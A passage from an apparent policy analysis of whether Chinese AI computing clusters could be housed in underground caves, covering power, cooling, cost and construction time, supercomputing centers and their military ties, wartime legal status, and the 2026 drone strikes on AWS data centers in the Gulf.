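| Rack | Power per rack | Racks needed for 100 MW | Source for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard rack | 2.5 kW | 40,000 | CCPIT |
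| Huawei Atlas 950 | about 100 kW | 1,000 | Huawei |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 690 | Shilov |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 190–230 kW | 435–526 | Hashrate Index |
| Nvidia Kyber | 600 kW | 167 | DatacenterDynamics |

Export restrictions make the Huawei row the most relevant for China. Each Atlas 950 cabinet holds 64 chips and covers less than a square meter. Huawei links these cabinets into a "SuperPoD", a group of machines that works as a single computer. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of the company's leaders, describes a full version with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets on 1,000 square meters. Huawei's current product page lists a maximum of 1,024 chips, so the full version may take longer to arrive, though both versions use the same cabinets.

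This kind of equipment is spreading in China. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai trade show in July displayed a similar system. The Chinese firm Sugon showed one with 100,000 AI chips.

The 128 compute cabinets in a full SuperPoD draw about 13 MW. In a cave with 30,000 square meters of floor, the size of Tencent's tunnels, computers couldn't fill the whole floor because a site also needs room for power equipment, cooling machinery, batteries and offices, as Tom's Hardware points out. By these figures, the cave could hold ten SuperPoDs, with 82,000 chips and about 130 MW, if computers took up a third of the floor, or 15, with 123,000 chips and about 190 MW, if they took up half.

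The estimate is lower if it is based on Lefdal, which DatacenterDynamics lists at 120,000 square meters and up to 200 MW, or 1.7 kilowatts per square meter. At that density, the same cave would support 50 MW, or about 32,000 Huawei chips, which is still a serious amount of AI computing. Lefdal's planners probably did not assume racks as dense as today's, so a newly equipped cave would likely support between 50 and 190 MW.

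Tencent's tunnels probably could not take such a load yet. They need 20 MW if each of their 50,000 planned servers draws 400 watts, a reasonable figure for an ordinary server. Filling them with AI cabinets would mean replacing most of the power and cooling equipment. Weight would also be a difficulty, because an Atlas 950 cabinet weighs 1,700 kilograms, or about two metric tons per square meter of its base, and half of the tunnels' floor space is presumably on the upper level.

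Heavy racks are easier to place on bedrock. Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, expects that in three or four years AI equipment will arrive as preassembled units weighing 35,000 pounds (16 metric tons). He says Lefdal is preparing wider doors and stronger floors for them.

Xu says Huawei's optical links work over more than 200 meters, so a cluster's chips can also be spread across several parallel tunnels instead of sharing one vast hall. Lefdal already divides its space into halls of 10 to 15 MW, each built as a separate structure. When Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* asked whether there was a limit to what could fit in the mountain, Andersson cited the power supply rather than the space.

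The same cave will probably hold more computing power with future chips. Huawei's planned Atlas 960 needs 2,200 square meters for 15,488 chips, slightly fewer chips per square meter than the Atlas 950. But each chip should be about twice as powerful, which would raise computing power per square meter by about 70 percent.

### Electricity, exhaust and fire

At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of computers draws 120 MW. Getting that much electricity into a hill is not hard. At 132 kilovolts, a common voltage for regional grids, the current is about 525 amperes, which a single set of three cables can carry.

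Lefdal has a connection of this kind. Its operator also put the transformers, which lower the voltage for use on site, in separate halls deep inside the mountain. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Datacenter Forum, Andersson wrote that the main reason was to keep out people, drones and "other unfriendly activity". The power lines to the mountain are still outside, as they would be at any site that depends on the grid.

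Underground hydropower stations handle far more electricity than the example site. The main cavern of the Wuhai pumped-storage station in Inner Mongolia is 170 meters long, 25 meters wide and 53.8 meters high, and will hold four 300 MW machines, according to Water Power Magazine. Their combined capacity of 1,200 MW is ten times the power of the example site. Hamel and Nixon (1978), in *Excavation of World's Largest Underground Powerhouse*, describe a Canadian station with 16 machines and a combined capacity of over 5,000 MW.

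These stations are good precedents for digging large halls and running power cables through rock, but not for cooling. A large generator loses only a percent or two of its power as heat, while a computer turns nearly all of its power into heat. 100 MW of computers therefore give off roughly as much heat as several gigawatts of generators.

Backup power is harder to provide. To supply 120 MW for a day, diesel generators would burn about 700 cubic meters of fuel. Diesel engines convert only roughly 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so they would also release about 180 MW of heat through hot exhaust and warm coolant, more than the computers give off. They would need a constant supply of fresh air, and their exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which can kill people in an enclosed space.

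Small sites can keep their backup generators in the same cavern as the servers. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, a data center about 30 meters below Stockholm that uses diesel engines from German submarines for backup power. For a large AI site, it would be simpler to put the generators outside the hill or in a separate cavern with its own air shafts.

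An AI training site may not need so many generators. Analysys Mason (2026) finds that AI clusters in countries with reliable grids often lack enough diesel backup for their full load. Operators reserve generators and batteries for equipment such as storage and networks, whose failure could destroy data or disrupt the whole site. If a tenth of the load had backup, the underground engines would need to supply only 12 MW, but the operator would lose training time in every long power cut.

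Fire is more dangerous underground than on the surface. Smoke can fill a tunnel quickly, firefighters have fewer ways in, and a burning lithium-ion battery gives off toxic and flammable gases. At Lefdal, which has only one entrance, everyone underground must carry a tracking device, and the operator has an agreement with the local fire department. Builders can reduce the danger with separate battery rooms, fire doors and smoke shafts, but these take up space and add cost. Intacture has nonetheless obtained the highest level of two international data center reliability standards, at least for its design.

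### What digging costs

Companies that sell underground space tend to describe it as cheap. According to Capacity, Lefdal spends only 40 to 50 percent of what an above-ground data center would cost. Realty+ reports that the French engineering firm APL has proposed new caverns 30 meters down, which APL says would be up to 20 percent cheaper than surface buildings. The law firm White & Case, however, calls underground construction expensive and "notoriously unpredictable", and notes that contractors will accept only limited risk. Miller also calls building underground expensive.

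Much of the disagreement over cost depends on whether the space has already been excavated. Miners had dug Lefdal's halls before any data center company arrived, and Miller notes that most underground data centers reuse caves, mines or military shelters. Guizhou Daily estimates that converting an old shelter costs 60 percent less than new construction, which is close to Lefdal's estimate. Such savings depend on finding a suitable site, and American operators told Fierce Network that there are too few suitable mines for underground data centers to become mainstream.

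Intacture gives a better idea of the price of new tunnels. The project cost over €50 million for 6 MW, or more than €8 million per megawatt. That may include some of the computers, and small sites usually cost more per megawatt than large ones. Oracle's underground data center in Jerusalem cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Scheer (2021). DatacenterDynamics gives its area as 14,000 square meters, so the price was at least $14,000 per square meter. It lies below five parking levels and a 17-story building, which is an expensive place to build.

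Tencent paid far less, investing 820 million yuan (about $120 million), or $4,000 per square meter of tunnel floor. If the tunnels support 20 MW, the cost is about $6 million per megawatt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives the same average for ordinary Chinese data centers, with a range of $5.5 million to $6.5 million. The comparison depends on the guess about server power, but it suggests that digging into a suitable hill did not make the project far more expensive than an ordinary data center.

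The building is the smaller part of the cost. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million and draws nearly 600 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk, so 100 MW of these systems would cost about $1.3 billion, compared with $600 million for an ordinary building. Epoch AI's estimate for the Inner Mongolia campus is much higher, at $8.4 billion for 221 MW including construction, or $3.8 billion per 100 MW.

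If going underground doubled the cost of the building, the total cost would rise by about 31 percent on ChinaTalk's figures and 16 percent on Epoch AI's. Either increase would matter to a company that competes on price, but a government that considered the cluster vital to national security might well accept it. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but the more the hardware costs, the smaller the percentage that building underground adds to the total.

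### How long it takes

The time needed depends mainly on how much rock must be removed. At Intacture's ratio of about 10,500 cubic meters per megawatt, a 100 MW site would require a little over a million cubic meters. Denser racks would greatly reduce this. Eight SuperPoDs need 8,000 square meters. With another 16,000 square meters for other equipment and a ceiling height of 7 meters, the halls would total about 170,000 cubic meters, plus access tunnels.

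Chinese hydropower projects show how fast such work can go:

- At Langjiang, builders took just over 49 months to dig 1.375 million cubic meters in 32 caverns, or about 28,000 cubic meters a month.
- At the Baihetan dam in southwestern China, they dug 25 million cubic meters in about four years, according to Global Times. That is over 500,000 cubic meters a month, with work in many tunnels at once.

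At Langjiang's pace, digging the halls for a 100 MW site would take between six months and three years, depending on how densely the operator packed them. Tencent dug for four months, which supports the lower end, although natural caves may have reduced the work. Intacture, which is much smaller, took just over two years from the company's founding to final tests.

Building on the surface is usually faster than building underground. SemiAnalysis finds that China routinely delivers 100 MW in under a year. Epoch AI's satellite images suggest that the first buildings in Inner Mongolia took about a year each, although a later group is on course to take two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that factory-made modules could save seven to nine months compared with conventional construction. Some of this saving is also available underground, where Tencent used factory-made modules.

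Converting an existing cavern can be just as quick. Green Mountain fitted out a 2.5 MW hall in under nine months, according to Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands its mountain hall data centre in Norway*. New customers at Lefdal typically wait about 12 months.

The delay from building underground may cost more than the excavation. Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate that each megawatt delivered a month early can bring in $500,000 of revenue. At that rate, delaying 100 MW by a year would lose $600 million in revenue, as much as an ordinary Chinese data center building costs. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that protecting AI projects would make them less competitive.

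However, the penalty could be smaller in China. If a developer has to wait for chips anyway, workers can dig in the meantime. A state could also excavate caverns before knowing which chips they would hold, though the doors might then be too narrow for the next generation of racks.

### From 10 megawatts to a gigawatt

Operators routinely build data centers of up to about 20 MW underground. Intacture has 6 MW, and the Israeli company Techtonic designed an underground site near Jerusalem for 16 MW, as DatacenterDynamics reports. At this scale, operators can choose from many old mines and shelters and can find enough power and cooling in most places.

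Building a data center of about 20 to 200 MW underground is difficult but possible. Lefdal is the only large example here, and it has the unusual advantages of an existing mine, a fjord and a region with up to 1 GW of wind and hydropower. It also grew slowly. Computer Weekly reported that it had 10 MW in operation in 2020, three years after opening, and it did not reach 80 MW until 2025. Its next phase would add 120 MW.

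No known underground data center comes close to a gigawatt. A gigawatt site would need 24 cubic meters of cooling water a second and a way to get rid of about half as much heat as a large nuclear reactor gives off. At Intacture's ratio of rock to power, builders would have to remove over 10 million cubic meters of rock, less than half of what was removed at Baihetan. Engineers have met each of these requirements separately, but not in one data center.

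Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the largest AI campuses cannot easily go underground, but they wrongly extend this to frontier computing in general. Liquid cooling and dense racks have made a 100 MW cave practical. A cluster of 100,000 of Huawei's latest chips would draw about 156 MW and fit in one to three caves the size of Tencent's. The Inner Mongolia campus, at its projected 700 MW, would need four to 14 such caves.

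## National supercomputing centers and military sites

Companies own most of the data centers described so far, but the Chinese state could also house AI computing in its national supercomputing centers or at military sites. Military researchers use some of the supercomputing centers, and the centers with published building details look like ordinary city offices. The armed forces have thousands of underground facilities, but no public source reports an AI cluster in any of them.

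### What the supercomputing centers are

A national supercomputing center is a state-backed institution that runs a very large computer and shares it among many users. The first opened in 2009 in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing. It serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies, according to Yee's April 2026 CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. Dakota Cary of the cybersecurity company SentinelOne told CNN that most of these clients would have little reason to maintain their own supercomputer.

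Zhengzhou Daily counted seven national supercomputing centers in March 2026. These are presumably the older ones in Tianjin, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Changsha, Jinan, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, since other lists include newer centers in cities such as Chengdu.

Local governments and universities handle much of the running of the national supercomputing centers. Zhengzhou University buys services for the center in its city. According to a 2021 university contract, the center's clients are companies, universities and research institutes in fields such as medicine, crop breeding and advanced equipment. The armed forces have also been involved from the start. Their National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) developed the Tianhe supercomputers in Tianjin and Guangzhou.

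Customers elsewhere can buy time through a national network called the supercomputing internet. Its online shop, SCNet, sells both AI and scientific computing.

### How they differ from AI clusters

A simulation of the weather or an explosion takes many steps, each starting from the results of the last, so small rounding errors can grow. Scientists therefore usually store each number in 64 bits. AI training can use less precise numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips can process much faster. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64.

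LineShine, the supercomputer at the Shenzhen center, has led the TOP500 since June 2026. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve equations using 64-bit arithmetic. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's speed as 2.198 exaflops, about 21 percent higher than that of the American runner-up, El Capitan. LineShine's main processors have built-in units for multiplying tables of numbers, and it has no GPUs or other separate accelerators.

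*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives LineShine a theoretical peak of 11 exaflops at 16-bit precision, about 0.7 percent of the AI computing that China counted at the end of 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 delivers about 300 petaflops at the same precision, according to SemiAnalysis, so 37 of those systems, with about 14,000 accelerators in total, would match LineShine. They would draw about 22 MW, roughly half the 42 MW that TOP500 lists for LineShine.

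LineShine could still train a large model. If it sustained 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it would complete 10^26 operations in nearly nine months. But scientists would have to give up the whole machine for that time, and they have other plans for it. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) reports that 22 applications have each used more than 10 million of its processor cores. Dongarra describes simulations of the climate, turbulence and the human brain, and a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds. The AI training Dongarra describes includes models of how atoms interact. These have billions of parameters (the values that training adjusts), while leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

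### What AI hardware the centers have

The largest AI cluster connected with the supercomputing system is in Zhengzhou, in central China. It is part of the supercomputing internet's "core node", which began trial operation in February 2026 with over 30,000 Chinese-made accelerators. The number reached 60,000 in April, according to a state media report relayed by the World Internet Conference (2026). The chips come from Sugon, a supercomputer company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Chik, a South China Morning Post reporter. In July, Sugon announced that it had completed a 100,000-chip system there, the Sugon 8000.

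If its chips match the average in Guizhou, the system has a peak of about 42 exaflops, nearly four times LineShine's. Li Bin, a senior vice president at Sugon, told China Securities Journal that leading Chinese AI companies had completed full training runs on about 10,000 of the chips, but that no model could yet run on all 100,000. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, which may be too high for Sugon's hardware, 10,000 chips would need 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. Li estimated that the whole system could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's current demand for answering users' questions. Sugon is already planning a second system of the same size with a Beijing research institute.

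The core node is probably separate from the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou. Zhengzhou Daily lists the national center and Sugon as two of the city's three main computing operations.

Much less is known about AI hardware at the other main centers:

- **Tianjin.** Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2010, had 7,168 Nvidia GPUs, which are far too old for today's large models. The center announced a language model of its own in 2023 but has published no count of modern accelerators.
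- **Guangzhou.** Tianhe-2 originally used Intel coprocessors, and NUDT replaced them with its own accelerators after the United States restricted exports. The center announced a successor, Tianhe Xingyi, in 2023, without a full public specification.
- **Wuxi.** Sunway TaihuLight has 10.6 million cores and no GPUs. Its successor has never appeared in the TOP500, but Chinese researchers described training experiments on it in *BaGuaLu* (2022). They used over 37 million cores and exceeded one exaflop at mixed precision, which shows that a machine without GPUs can run very large AI jobs.

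The TOP500 can't fill these gaps. Its November 2026 edition includes only 18 Chinese systems, compared with 163 American ones, because Chinese operators stopped submitting most of their new machines years ago.

### The US blacklistings

Governments have long worried about what Chinese scientists might do with fast computers. People's Daily reports that in the 1980s, imported machines had to be kept in glass rooms while foreign staff held the keys and checked the data. The main American export control today is the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a license before sending US technology to any listed organization.

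| Year | Organizations added | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The centers in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha, and NUDT | Officials believed that the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers served nuclear explosive activities |
| 2019 | Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a military research institute owned the Wuxi institute |
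| 2021 | The centers in Shenzhen, Wuxi, Zhengzhou and Jinan, and three chip companies | Support for military actors, military modernization or weapons of mass destruction programs |

The 2015 and 2021 rounds cover all seven of the older centers. The reasons given in 2015 are fairly specific, and they are plausible because countries that have stopped testing nuclear weapons rely on simulations instead. The United States runs such simulations on El Capitan.

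The grounds for the 2021 listings are vaguer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives one explanation for all seven organizations and joins its parts with "and/or", so a reader can't tell whether the Shenzhen center, for example, had helped to design weapons or had only served a military client. The legal standard is also low, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organization has acted against US interests or might do so. The notice gives no evidence, so the listings show what US officials believed but not how much military work each center does.

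### The alleged theft from Tianjin

The alleged theft of files from the Tianjin center provides more direct evidence. On February 4, 2026, a seller offered the data on a hacking forum, according to a chronology by the aviation site Fliegerfaust. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram.

In March, the cybersecurity blog NetAskari described a few gigabytes of the samples in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, including handbooks, radar data, login details and simulations of weapons striking targets. One document, marked secret for ten years, was a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition. It contained computer models of several bunkers, an aircraft carrier and an American HIMARS rocket launcher, a type that Taiwan has bought. NetAskari judged the samples genuine. Cary, who also reviewed them, told CNN they were what one would expect from a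 supercomputing center with so many kinds of customers.

The seller, FlamingChina, claims to have over 10 petabytes of data, including files linked to NUDT and to China's main state aircraft manufacturers. A person claiming to be the hacker told Marc Hofer, who writes NetAskari, that the download took about six months. That would require copying around 5 gigabits a second, day and night, without being noticed. Cary thinks the thief could have avoided detection by spreading the traffic across many servers, while Hofer suspects an insider helped. CNN could not verify the data's origin, and PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* reports that some security researchers are skeptical.

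The public samples amount to less than a millionth of the claimed total. If genuine, they are still good evidence that weapons developers use the Tianjin center. They concern conventional weapons, so they don't confirm the nuclear work that US officials alleged in 2015. The reviewers also don't describe any training of large AI models.

### What "88 of 856" measures

The best-known figure on military ties to China's AI data centers in general comes from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a commercial intelligence company, and SCSP, an American nonprofit that works on technology competition. According to the report, at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in these data centers have ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under US restrictions. The figure counts organizations, so it does not show what share of the data centers the military uses.

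Strider started with 207 data centers, about half of them operating and the rest only announced. It found 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, then added the direct parent companies of the businesses among them, which brought the total to 856. Most of the organizations were therefore included because they own part of one of those businesses.

Strider then found 59 organizations with military ties, 53 with defense industry ties and 29 with ties to restricted entities, with some in more than one group. A company can qualify by registering as a military supplier, trading with a state arms manufacturer, or having a restricted company as a customer. None of these ties shows that the military uses a particular data center. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would all have military ties by a similar test, because they share a large Pentagon cloud contract.

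Research partnerships are even weaker evidence. Of the 318 direct participants, 25 had worked on AI research with institutes affiliated with the Chinese military since 2017. Slightly more, 28, had done so with organizations in Japan or the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and 18 had done both.

The count could also miss a lot. Strider looked for publicly announced facilities, so it would not have found a secret military data center.

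Its case study of the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center is more informative than the total. The center, a joint project of Huawei and two state-owned companies, advertises "smart military" services such as drone development and databases for the armed forces. This shows that a large AI center is seeking military work, but not how much it has won.

### Ordinary buildings with military users

Building records for the new Shenzhen center describe an office complex. The city's 2023 planning permit covers three buildings with up to 15 floors above ground and four below, the tallest just under 80 meters high. Of the 116,815 square meters of floor space, 4,000, or 3.4 percent, are for civil air defense. Many ordinary buildings have a civil air defense shelter, and the permit gives no protection grade.

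The permit assigns the rest of the underground space to parking, so the computer is probably above ground. LineShine's cabinets cover only about 333 square meters and would fit inside the shelter, but no source places them there. The shelter would also need equipment to remove 42 MW of heat.

Journalists can visit the Zhengzhou core node, where a China Securities Journal reporter watched through a large glass wall as liquid boiled around the chips to cool them. In Tianjin, news photographers have photographed both the building and its computers. The protection described in the 2021 contract for the national center in Zhengzhou is against hackers.

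No public source describes rock cover, blast doors or a numbered protection grade for the computer halls of any national center. Some rooms could have undisclosed protection, but on present evidence the centers are ordinary buildings, some with military users.

### What shared use changes in law

Military users can make a building a lawful target. The usual test is the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. China has joined the treaty. The United States hasn't, but it uses nearly the same definition.

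The test has two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An entry on a US export blacklist does not by itself show that an object meets either part, since officials can list an organization merely for posing a risk.

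A data center that commanders use to choose targets during a war clearly contributes to military action, and disabling it would have an immediate effect. Weapons simulations in Tianjin are a harder case because a design in progress may not reach the battlefield for years. An attacker could argue that weapons research has a military purpose, but a critic could reply that the advantage from stopping it is too remote to be definite.

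A cluster that trains commercial AI models is harder still to classify. The US military's legal manual permits attacks on objects that sustain a country's ability to fight, which in some circumstances can include economic targets. Many other governments and legal scholars reject that view as too broad. Under the narrower view, an attacker would need evidence that the cluster's models served the armed forces, or that the state intended them to.

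Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. At a shared center, that harm includes deaths among staff and neighbors and damage to any parts of the site that remain civilian. Lawyers disagree about how far to count indirect effects, such as the loss of weather forecasts or medical research. An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which could mean striking at night or interrupting the service without destroying the building.

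Sharing a site with the military removes some of a civilian center's legal protection, though the presence of civilians still limits what an attacker may do. The defending state must also, as far as feasible, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Several of the national centers are in large cities.

These rules concern conduct during a war. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter generally prohibits the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A government that bombed a data center to slow a rival's AI program would need to justify using force at all, even if the building had military users.

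### How shared use could cause escalation

Shared use also makes an attack harder for the country attacked to interpret. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton argues that conventional attacks on systems with both nuclear and nonnuclear roles could make a country fear for its nuclear forces. He focuses mainly on systems such as early-warning satellites and communications.

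Attacking a weapons simulation center would be much less dangerous than attacking an AI cluster inside a nuclear command bunker. If US officials were right in 2015 that the Tianjin and Guangzhou centers were used for nuclear research, an attack on either would damage that research, but China could still launch its existing missiles. Its leaders would have time to find out what had happened. If the cluster in the bunker were attacked, commanders there could reasonably conclude that someone was trying to disable their nuclear forces, even if the attacker meant only to stop the AI work.

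Even at a civilian site, uncertainty about who uses the computers could lead to misjudgment. Zhengzhou Daily names the Information Engineering University, a military school, among the institutions that support computing in the city, but doesn't report that the school uses the new cluster. An attacker might assume that it does, while the Chinese government might see a strike on the cluster as an attack on civilian science.

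### Caves from the Third Front

China's armed forces and defense industries have far more experience underground than its data center companies do. Much of it dates from the Third Front, which took about 40 percent of national spending on new construction between 1964 and 1980. Planners wanted defense factories to be close to mountains, dispersed, and in caves where necessary. Most plants were in remote valleys, and some of the most sensitive were inside the hills.

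The largest publicly known cave from this period is the 816 plant at Fuling, in what is now Chongqing. The government meant it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. According to Chinese accounts, over 60,000 people worked on it from 1967 and removed about 1.5 million cubic meters of rock. They built more than 20 kilometers of tunnels and a main hall nearly 80 meters high. The government canceled the project in 1984, before it produced anything, and opened the site to tourists in 2010.

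The 816 plant has 104,000 square meters of floor space, about three and a half times as much as Tencent's tunnels. At Intacture's ratio of excavated volume to power, a cave of this size would hold computers drawing roughly 140 MW. The plant is a useful precedent for the size of cave China can build, but it is open to visitors and is not a hidden data center.

Many Third Front factories later closed or moved to cities because operating in remote valleys was expensive. Guizhou wants to reuse old shelters, but dampness, narrow entrances and weak power connections could offset some of the expected savings.

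### Missile tunnels and command bunkers

Modern military construction is on a much larger scale. Recent editions of the Pentagon's annual report on China's military describe thousands of underground facilities and say China builds more each year. The facilities protect command posts, supplies, missiles, aircraft and ships. The Pentagon connects the program to China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which requires forces that can survive a first strike. Earlier editions report that the program became more urgent to China's planners after they watched American air campaigns in the 1990s.

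China's best-known underground military sites are its missile tunnels. Chinese media reported in 2009 that the missile force had built some 5,000 kilometers of them. Phillip Karber of Georgetown University drew wide attention to the network in 2011 and suggested that it might hide up to 3,000 nuclear warheads. Other specialists rejected that estimate, partly because the length of a tunnel is weak evidence of what is inside. It is equally weak evidence that the tunnels hold AI accelerators.

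China also has command bunkers near its capital. The best known is the Western Hills complex, which dates from the Cold War. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the military was building a much larger command center outside Beijing, at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. The newspaper cited satellite images and current and former American officials, who believed the site would include bunkers to protect leaders in a nuclear war. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it had no knowledge of the project.

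These projects leave little doubt that China can dig large, deep spaces and fit them with heavy doors and protected communications. Like underground hydropower stations, they are weaker evidence that it can cool a large AI cluster underground, because missiles and headquarters give off far less heat. Nobody has publicly reported cooling equipment on Lefdal's scale in a Chinese bunker.

### Are there AI accelerators in military tunnels?

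No public source reports a cluster of AI accelerators in a particular Chinese military tunnel or bunker, or provides photographs, contracts or technical documents showing one. Such clusters could exist, since the armed forces have the space and a command center would be a natural place for computers that analyze intelligence or help officers plan. The 2,000 chips at Lianghekou are in civilian tunnels at a hydropower station.

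Procurement records show that the military buys AI chips. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in public military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed in America. Reuters found later tenders for Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China. In one case from January 2024, an unnamed military body in Wuxi had sought three A100 chips and then one H100.

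These quantities suit laboratories and small servers. The records don't show that the chips are underground, and the records are far from complete because the military keeps many contracts secret. The military could also rent computing time at a center like the one in Chengdu without buying chips.

A small cluster is easier to keep secret than a large one. Satellite analysts look for the power and cooling equipment that a 100 MW site needs outdoors. A 10 MW room inside an existing base would be much less conspicuous. It could hold about 6,400 of Huawei's newest accelerators, enough to run advanced models for many military users but too few to train a leading one quickly.

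## What it takes to put a facility out of action

There is no public record of an attack on an underground data center, so estimates have to start from two related cases. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit ordinary Amazon data centers in the Gulf, putting a site out of service for more than six months. In June 2025, the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest bombs on a uranium enrichment plant inside an Iranian mountain. A data center at the same depth would probably be at least as hard to destroy, but it would be easier to interrupt because it needs far more power and cooling from outside.

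### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. A Shahed is a small propeller-driven aircraft that explodes when it hits its target, usually with a warhead of around 50 kilograms. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, calls the UAE strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

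Besides the damage from the explosions, AWS reported water damage from firefighting and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). At one site, the fire department shut off both the power supply and the backup generators while it fought the flames, according to an AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Backup generators therefore can't keep a data center running when firefighters need the electricity off.

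AWS groups its data centers into availability zones, which are separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. Iran's strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services were among those that failed.

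In April, Amazon's Bahrain cloud region lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian strike had set a company's facility on fire. The company was reportedly Batelco, a telecom operator that hosts AWS equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims it has hit Oracle data center in Dubai*. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that, at the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in Bahrain and the UAE to take several months. In the UAE, 37 services were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

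On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover the data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continues on the other two UAE zones and that the next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE but has given no completion date.

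Customers recovered much faster than the buildings. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data were those whose only copy was in the data centers that were hit.

Six months is a poor estimate of how quickly a determined operator could repair a data center. AWS had little reason to rush expensive equipment back within range of Iranian drones, because Iran kept attacking Bahrain and AWS could send customers to other regions. A Chinese developer with no spare cluster would be in more of a hurry. AWS also hasn't published how many servers it lost or whether they included AI accelerators.

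Still, the strikes show how little force an ordinary data center can withstand. Tom's Hardware estimates that the processors at a site with 50,000 of Nvidia's recent models are worth $4.16 billion, while most published estimates put the price of a Shahed drone in the tens of thousands of dollars. One drone would not destroy all those processors, but the fire and water that follow can spread well beyond the room it hits.

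### The disputed strike on Oracle

Iran also claimed to have hit a Dubai data center belonging to Oracle, another American cloud company, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Dubai's government called the reports "fake news", according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes?*. On April 4 the government announced that debris from an intercepted weapon had struck the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district. CGTN's *Debris hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, no injuries reported* (2026) reports limited damage.

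According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the attack damaged an Oracle data center. Dubai's announcement mentions only a building and its facade. The government had reasons to minimize the damage, and DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly downplayed or distorted the impact of Iranian drone strikes. Neither the denial nor Iran's claim settles the matter, so the incident is not good evidence of what it takes to disable a data center.

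### Why depth protects

A penetrating bomb has a thick steel case, a fairly small explosive charge and a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. Only momentum carries it through the ground, so how far it travels depends on its speed, its weight relative to its width, and the strength of the material it hits. It travels much less far through hard, unbroken rock than through soil.

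Designers can't overcome this just by making bombs faster or heavier. Above a certain speed the case bends or breaks on impact, and an aircraft has to be able to carry the bomb. Published American figures show how slowly depth increases with weight:

- A 2,000-pound penetrator, the common size, can pass through up to about 1.8 meters of reinforced concrete.
- The 5,000-pound GBU-28 can pass through about 6 meters of concrete or 30 meters of earth.
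- The 30,000-pound GBU-57, the largest, can reach about 60 meters below the surface. The US military doesn't specify the material, and the depth in hard rock is presumably lower.

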